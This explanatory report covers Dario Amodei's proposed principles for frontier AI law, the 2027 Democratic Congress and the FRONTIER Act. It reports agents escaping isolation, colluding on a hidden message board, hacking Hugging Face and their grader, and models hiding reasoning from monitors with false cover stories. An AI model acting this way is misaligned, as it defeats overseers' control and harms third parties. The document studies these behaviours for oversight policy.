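# Dario Amodei's proposals to pace frontier AI and the Democratic Congress of January 2027

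## The essay, the election and the terms needed to follow them

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on what a US law governing the most capable AI models should contain. The Democratic Party had won both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president and can veto what they pass. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, while Democratic leaders have joined those calls. Amodei calls the essay "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", which someone would still have to turn into a bill.

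Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI and Google. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to profit, and its shares trade on the stock market. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the shares rose sharply on the day of the essay, though a one-day rise doesn't show that the essay caused it.

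By his own account, Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine, and was working on its risks by 2016. He founded Anthropic on a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". Under this theory, a developer that builds good models and visibly takes care can push its rivals to copy its precautions, because they all compete for the same recruits and customers. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that the theory works best for the company in the lead, but that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

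Some of his readers see that as a major concession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), that this draws its competitors into the race, and that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate".

### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best current models from Anthropic and OpenAI qualify, but a small model that finishes text messages on a phone doesn't, even if it is new. A model that led the field two years ago is probably no longer a frontier model, so any law on frontier models needs a way to determine which models count.

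Internal deployment is a company's use of a model inside its own operations, whether or not the public can use it. If a developer starts using a newly trained model to write code for its own engineers in March and starts selling it in June, a rule that applies only at public release would not cover the three months of internal deployment.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models, to any degree. The term covers a lot of routine work. For years, AI companies have used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. Amodei gives both as examples in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

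Full RSI is the extreme case, in which each model designs and trains its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet, that it may be able to in the near future, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to try. The word "full" matters because his own engineers do less extreme forms of RSI every day, and he doesn't want to outlaw those.

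Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. As a small example, Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the security around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its developers intend). A pause stops the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

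### The September essay

The November essay is a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published in September 2026. In the earlier essay, he argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. People had been proposing similar slowdowns since 2023, but he thinks they made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in the world on their own), and they weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviors, so researchers have something to study. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and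 they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind about the pace. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, which he wrote was mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He called it "recursive self-improvement", without the later distinction between RSI and full RSI, and wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He cited accounts from OpenAI and from Anthropic itself as evidence that it had begun, so the public is largely relying on companies' descriptions of their own work on this point.

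His other reason was an attack in July. According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), AI agents running inside OpenAI's infrastructure broke out between 8 and 20 July 2026 and then broke into various systems belonging to other organizations. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned and that some agents had been using since May. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran from 8 to 20 July, 1,196 found the board, and more than 700 of those used it to discuss cheating.

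The main outside account of the multi-day hack of Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior. Two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the investigation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the three spent six days on site at OpenAI, and that roughly 700 agents coordinated to pursue goals none of them could have achieved alone.

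Amodei was struck by how the agents behaved as a group. Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the rest could succeed, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a later swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

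Outside investigators examined what the agents did in July, but the botnet is Amodei's own extrapolation. Counted from September 2026, it falls between March and September 2027, within the new Congress's first nine months. He also declined to treat the incident as one rival's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The plan he drew from all this had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

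The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee who check a developer's safety practices from inside. Amodei wanted every frontier company to host a team of them permanently. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished models. He took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, and he named METR as an example of a suitable organization. METR's six days at OpenAI were a brief version of this, after the damage was done. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. In the November essay, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

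In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is presumably a large part of the problem, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

The third step is global. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply. In practice this means China. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he paired talks with China on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls".

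### The five principles

In November Amodei turned from this plan to legislation. He named five elements that he thinks an effective federal law needs at the least. In substance, as Stanton and Lifland quote them, they are:

1. Risk assessments: a company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model each time it begins training it or deploying it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
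2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models for risks in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to give outside assessors roughly employee-like access, so that they can judge whether its safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described.
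4. A speed limit to prevent full RSI: for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models.
5. Pacing the frontier: legislation would moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Embedded evaluators carry over directly from September, and the fifth principle takes up the limits on the rate of progress from the second step. Global coordination isn't on the list, and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Amodei mentions it sparingly in the new essay. Amodei's comments on China are mostly about keeping it behind while American companies take more care. Stanton quotes him calling for strong export controls on chips and semiconductor equipment, blocks on China's remote access to data centers, and better protection of model weights and algorithmic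 secrets. Anthropic has started to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, including a 14-day version of the waiting period.

### The new Congress

The Democratic majorities were larger than the first reports suggested. On election night, NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) counted seven Senate seats that had flipped from Republican control: Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Mississippi and Alaska later brought the total to nine. Alaska was the last Senate race settled, and Deccan Chronicle's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026) reported the result on 18 November. The final division is 56 to 44, with the 56 including two independents who sit with the Democrats, as Stevenson notes in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* This is the party's largest Senate majority since the opening months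 of Barack Obama's presidency.

*Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reports 260 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans, with two undecided. The 260th came on 3 December, when the Associated Press called Minnesota's 1st district for the Democrat Jake Johnson, who led by 317 votes after a recount of more than 325,000 ballots. That call superseded an NBC News estimate of 259 to 176, which still appears in some coverage. The two undecided districts, both in Louisiana, hold runoffs on 12 December. Both heavily favor Republicans, according to a New Orleans Times-Picayune report quoted in Political Wire's *Final Two House Races to Be Decided December 12* (2026), so the likely final count is 260 to 175.

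The 120th Congress starts work on 3 January 2027, according to Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026), and lasts until 3 January 2029. Trump's term ends seventeen days later, on 20 January 2029, so he will sign or veto any AI legislation this Congress passes.

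## Why the principles came out in November 2026

Amodei published the essay setting out his five principles 27 days after the election and 34 days before the new Congress starts work. Decent evidence suggests that the essay was useful to lawmakers who were drafting bills at the time, but the evidence that Anthropic chose the date for that reason is much weaker.

The main events, from the September essay onward, were:

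- 12 September: Amodei publishes the first pacing essay, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a two-part newsletter commentary on the November essay.
- 16 October: Politico reveals a confidential draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts.
- 20 October: After a backlash, Anthropic says it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).
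- 3 November: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November: Draft House bills on frontier AI appear. Anthropic's shares start trading the same day.
- 24 November: Axios reports that many AI company employees doubt their strongest models are safe to release.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes the five principles. OpenAI's leaders publish an essay of their own hours later.
- Early December: Two House Democrats and a Republican move to launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).
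- 7 December: Amodei says some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for legislative text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).
- 3 January 2027: The new Congress starts work.

### Was the essay useful to lawmakers?

Lawmakers were working on bills but were short of workable definitions. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress, in addition to the House drafts. On 18 November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He warned that unless someone worked out the mechanisms soon, policymakers would "reach for a flawed version tomorrow". Twelve days later, Amodei proposed how long a waiting period should last and said which of two methods he preferred for slowing the whole industry.

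Anthropic also says that Congress asked for its help. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote in October that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Amodei said much the same on 7 December. He added that he had not read the resulting text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, apparently referring to the October draft.

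Both men work for Anthropic, and neither named the offices. A request for text in the autumn doesn't show that anyone in Congress used the November essay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

### Did Anthropic choose the date for Congress?

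Amodei came closest to stating a motive in a post on X, where he wrote that the next few months are "going to be an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would argue for strong guardrails at the state and federal levels. Newsweek quoted the post in December but didn't give its date, so it could have come before or after the essay. Either way, he was clearly watching the legislative calendar and meant to take part, which is some evidence about his motive, though he didn't say he had timed the essay to match.

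Amodei opens the essay by explaining why he is writing, but he doesn't mention the election or the new Congress there. He says only that "It is now time to take further steps". In a later passage on state law, which Mowshowitz quotes, he gives "the urgency of the situation today" as his reason for haste. Mowshowitz also lists three bills aimed at China that Amodei supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), apparently as additions to the annual defense bill. Congress usually passes that bill in December, so at least part of the essay seems to concern the outgoing Congress.

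Amodei had also held most of these views for months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's framework from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that requiring developers to describe their safety practices was no longer enough. The September essay added embedded evaluators and the call to slow down. The core position was public seven weeks before anyone voted, and Amodei would probably have published something similar if Republicans had held Congress. The clearest addition in November was the waiting period. As far as Parekh can tell, no head of a frontier AI company had previously proposed a government speed limit on RSI.

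Another possible explanation for the date is that the proposals weren't ready earlier. In his October statement, Cimino said that some ideas, including those in the first pacing essay, were "so new" that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. If so, the company probably couldn't have published principles for a pacing law before the election. Securities rules also restrict what a company can say in public while it is going public, which may have made early November a difficult time to publish, but this is a guess.

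### Other explanations for the timing

Anthropic had a reputation to repair after its draft AI bill leaked. The October draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. According to Bot Mutiny, it would also have overridden some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, as "on the defensive".

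The November principles are tougher in the places where critics had attacked the draft. Parekh reads them as letting an agency stop a training run even without an imminent risk, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic was answering its critics or had simply finished the work that Cimino described.

Amodei's own stated reason is **the pace of AI progress**, and an outside evaluator has supplied some evidence for it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as it had the year before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes a similar finding to METR, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly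 twice as fast with help from AI. This supports his concern but is awkward for him, because his company was speeding up while calling for a slowdown. He dates the acceleration to the summer, so it better explains why he would write such an essay in the second half of 2026 than why he published it on 30 November.

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models were safe to release. According to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and those models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning from human monitors or gave them a false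 "cover story". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about whether to deploy future frontier models only internally.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean anything from a few dozen people to most of the staff. But neither company denied the account in the replies Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Amodei's first principle applies the same reasoning by covering internal deployment.

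The Axios article probably didn't prompt the essay, because Anthropic had already told investors about its most visible concession, the delayed training run, as EconoTimes reported on 19 November in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The staff unrest behind the article could well have moved Amodei toward pacing, but it predates both essays and had been building for at least four months when he published the principles. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September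 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was moving in the same direction. By 24 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Amodei's essay credits OpenAI for a new measure of AI capability, so he was clearly following its recent work. A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

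The two essays may have appeared within hours of each other because one company hurried to publish first, because the second hurried to respond, or by coincidence. Parekh points out that OpenAI's essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. This suggests that Anthropic stood to gain by leading, since OpenAI offered no competing proposal for legislation.

**Investors.** Anthropic had been a public company for only eleven days. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price, set on 18 November, was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50. The company raised $93.5 billion in the largest flotation on record, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), but the shares then fell along with other technology stocks.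 Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reported that they dropped as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed at $81.91.

Parekh writes that on the day of the essay Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85 in early trading, "on the news". The Reuters story in The Straits Times gives the same figures but doesn't link them to the essay. An 8% rise to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50, so more than half of the recovery from $81.91 happened before Amodei published the essay. MSCI, the index company, was also due to add Anthropic to its global standard indexes at the close of trading that day, which requires funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

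Investors may not have wanted this essay, in which Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models and confirmed the training delay. Anthropic's prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. The Reuters story cites investor pressure as a reason Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter than the one Amodei recommends. A subtler version of the investor explanation makes more sense. Shareholders will dislike restraint that makes Anthropic lose ground to its rivals, and a law that binds every frontier company would remove much of that disadvantage. This would give a newly listed company a good reason to want legislation, but it's an inference from Anthropic's situation, and nobody at the company has said it.

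The leaked bill and the slow drafting fit the date best, because both explain why Anthropic had something new to say about legislation in late November and not in September. The coming Congress gave it a reason not to wait much longer. Anthropic may still have chosen the date deliberately.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its own regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when this got it accused of capture.

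Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, made the accusation in response to Amodei's post about an intense time for legislation. As Newsweek reports it, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The heads of technology companies write the laws that are supposed to regulate them.
2. The same companies set up political action committees, which fund politicians' campaigns.
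3. Politicians won't act against the people who fund them. In Massie's words, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it".
4. So the industry gets to shape regulation in ways that harm consumers.

The first premise has good support, since Anthropic wrote a draft bill and showed it to lawmakers in private, which a spokesperson confirmed. Terry makes a related complaint about the November essay, that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. The second premise is also true of the industry, since AI companies spent money on the 2026 campaigns.

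The third premise is the weak one. Some members of Congress want to go well beyond anything Amodei has proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Voters also push Congress the other way from the donors, and 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. Massie's argument requires the donors to win every time, which seems too strong. He isn't against regulation. He concludes that the president and cabinet secretaries will have to break the cycle because Congress won't.

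In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a version of the charge that doesn't depend on campaign money. Writing five days after the September essay, he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. On this view, Amodei can be sincere and still be the wrong person to set the pace. Hashim's complaint about the October draft adds another route to capture, in which a company supports a mild law early so that Congress doesn't pass a stricter one later.

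Amodei replies that the industry can't be left to regulate itself, because that fails if even one company defects. If Anthropic kept a new model away from AI research for 60 days and a competitor didn't, the competitor could make up much of the distance between them in that time, since Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The others would then have to drop their own restraint or fall behind. A law prevents this by binding every company at once.

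This is a good answer to people who ask why Anthropic doesn't slow down by itself. It doesn't really answer Massie or Karpf. They object to AI companies setting the terms, not to binding rules, so they could agree with everything Amodei says about defection and still want someone else to write the law.

### Who would bear the costs

If the principles were an attempt at capture, they should burden Anthropic less than its rivals, and some of them probably would. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so a legal requirement for embedded evaluators would change less there than at a company that has none. The fifth principle may also suit Anthropic. Amodei now wants to pace the industry by blocking models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff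 from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. A company that has invested less in safety would presumably be blocked sooner.

Other parts would hurt Anthropic at least as much as anyone else. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is four to six times as long as the one it has adopted voluntarily. The wait hurts most for whichever company gains most from using its own models in research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic gains a lot. The leading developer would also be the first to reach any capability threshold, and so the first to risk having the government block its model. Amodei opposes letting companies use compliance with the law as a shield against lawsuits, which is a strange position for a company looking for protection. And the principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, whereas in the typical case of regulatory capture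 a large company supports expensive rules to keep small ones out.

The proposals that most one-sidedly benefit Anthropic are the measures against China that Amodei wants alongside the five principles. Besides the export controls, he called in a post on X for a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. Export controls cost chipmakers such as Nvidia some sales, but Anthropic would give up very little.

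## Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators

The first three of Amodei's principles are ways to find out how dangerous a model is, and they differ mainly in who checks it. In a risk assessment, the company checks its own model. In outside testing, a government agency or an organization it licenses checks the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and check the company as well as the model.

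The company's own assessment, due at the start of each training run or internal deployment, would include "alignment, monitoring, and security risks", in wording Lifland quotes. The company would have to assess what the model tends to do, whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved, and how easily someone could steal it. Stanton reports that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.

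The government could block training runs and internal deployments as well as releases, so at least some outside tests would have to happen well before a model goes on sale.

Embedded evaluators could catch problems that the other two checks would miss. Suppose a company claims to monitor every AI agent it runs. Its own risk assessment would repeat the claim, and an outside test of the model couldn't check it, because the monitoring isn't part of the model. An evaluator inside the company could check the logs to see whether the monitoring was on. Some of OpenAI's agents had used their message board for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so an embedded evaluator would have had time to find it. But the evaluator might still have missed it, since OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and the agents were still using the board in July.

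Anthropic's own practice shows why Amodei thinks self-assessment isn't enough. The company publishes risk reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that although these reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

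### Why internal deployment is covered

Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models it sells. California already has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country. The bigger change is that Amodei's principles also cover the earlier stages of training and internal deployment.

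The July attack, which began inside OpenAI and involved no customer, is the best argument for checking how companies run their models internally. A rule triggered by a product launch would not have required anyone to check how OpenAI was running its models. It would also miss a model that a company never releases or that thieves copy before launch.

A rule that requires inspections only when a model is released could make things worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models to themselves and use them for research. In November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating that option.

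Covering internal deployment makes it harder to define a "new frontier model", because internal models have no launch date to use. Companies train and adjust models all the time, and many of these versions are never released. If each one counts as new, the assessments will probably become a formality. But if only big jumps count, a company could take many small steps and never have to do an assessment. Any law based on this principle needs a definition that avoids both problems.

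### What Anthropic and OpenAI already allow

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). *An update on independent evaluators*, which the company published on 15 October, gives the details. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

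OpenAI announced its own version in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

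These are real concessions, but the companies keep a lot of control. The agreed scope of an assessment can leave out the area where the problem is. For example, an assessor whose job is to study how a finished model works may have no reason to read the messages that agents send each other. Even when a company redacts honestly, readers can't tell whether the missing lines contain a trade secret or something embarrassing.

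Amodei's comparison with banking shows what a law would add. Bank examiners work for the government. A bank can't refuse or remove them, and their agency can order it to fix the problems they find. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. They can publish what they find, which has some value, but they can't make the company act on it. Voluntary arrangements also don't cover developers that decline to have evaluators, although Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry.

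### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The most developed attempt to put such a system into federal law is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, three days after the OpenAI attack ended, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

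The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It then sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a report on each new model when it releases it, covering the model's intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
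- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety practices on a continuing basis.

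An auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. This is a concern because it isn't obvious what the existing frameworks require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria to work out what each company had committed to. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the IVO, unlike the auditor, would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough.

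The bill counts a company's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. To apply the test, the IVO would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and an expert in cyberattacks has no special ability to judge how much good a model will do for medicine.

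An IVO would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a report before officials saw it. The company would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and the IVO would have to record any material limits on its access. The company could redact the public version, but officials could challenge a redaction they thought too broad. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's voluntary arrangement appears to include an outside check on redactions.

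Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in comments collected by Capitol Releases. Purser called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for some improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee might know that the company is breaking its framework long before an incident occurs.

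### How the bill compares with the principles

The July bill predates both of Amodei's pacing essays, so it isn't surprising that they don't match exactly.

| | Amodei's principle | FRONTIER Act, July version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | At the start of each training run and internal deployment, with public disclosure of serious incidents | A report at release, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and confidential incident reports | No assessment at the start of training; the public gets only anonymized yearly totals of incidents |
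| Outside testing | Mandatory tests of frontier models by government or licensed organizations | A licensed IVO assesses the company's safeguards at least every six months | No required test of each new model before its use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at all frontier companies | Access on request to records, staff and systems | No permanent presence; only very large developers need an IVO |

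The tiers create another gap, which matters a lot for internal deployment. To count as large or very large, a developer needs revenue as well as spending. A rule on internal deployment should cover a company that raises $20 billion, trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own research. But such a company would have no sales, so it wouldn't count as large unless an affiliate had revenue. It would need no framework, auditor or IVO, and it would never have to publish a model report, because it would never release anything. It would have to report serious incidents, but the bill would impose few other duties on it unless the Commerce Department found an imminent catastrophic risk.

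The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will probably be able to build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and the department couldn't cover those models unless Congress changed the law. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) instead proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and using revenue and spending to identify very large developers. This approach is tied more closely to danger, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it.

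Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add language on containment (keeping a model inside the environment where it's supposed to run). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Subramanyam was responding to the Hugging Face attack and wanted the committee to take up the bill in September.

### Trahan's November version

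On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The update goes further than the July bill. It would guarantee evaluators' access, have the government assign evaluators to companies, and require companies to report near misses. Officials could issue companies corrective orders, requiring them to fix a named safety failing without stopping the model, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties. The update would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

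The change on near misses fills a gap in the July bill, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control. But if an agent tried to break out of its test environment and failed because an engineer happened to have fixed the relevant flaw the day before, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, since nobody had lost control of anything. Regulators would want to hear about that case because the next company may not have fixed the flaw. It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss, though, because models quite often try things they shouldn't in testing, and regulators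 could overlook serious reports if they received too many trivial ones.

The new office is the third proposal for who should run the system. A June draft gave the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department, according to a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The July bill gave the job to a new Under Secretary for AI Security. All three versions keep the job inside the Commerce Department, and so under a member of the president's cabinet.

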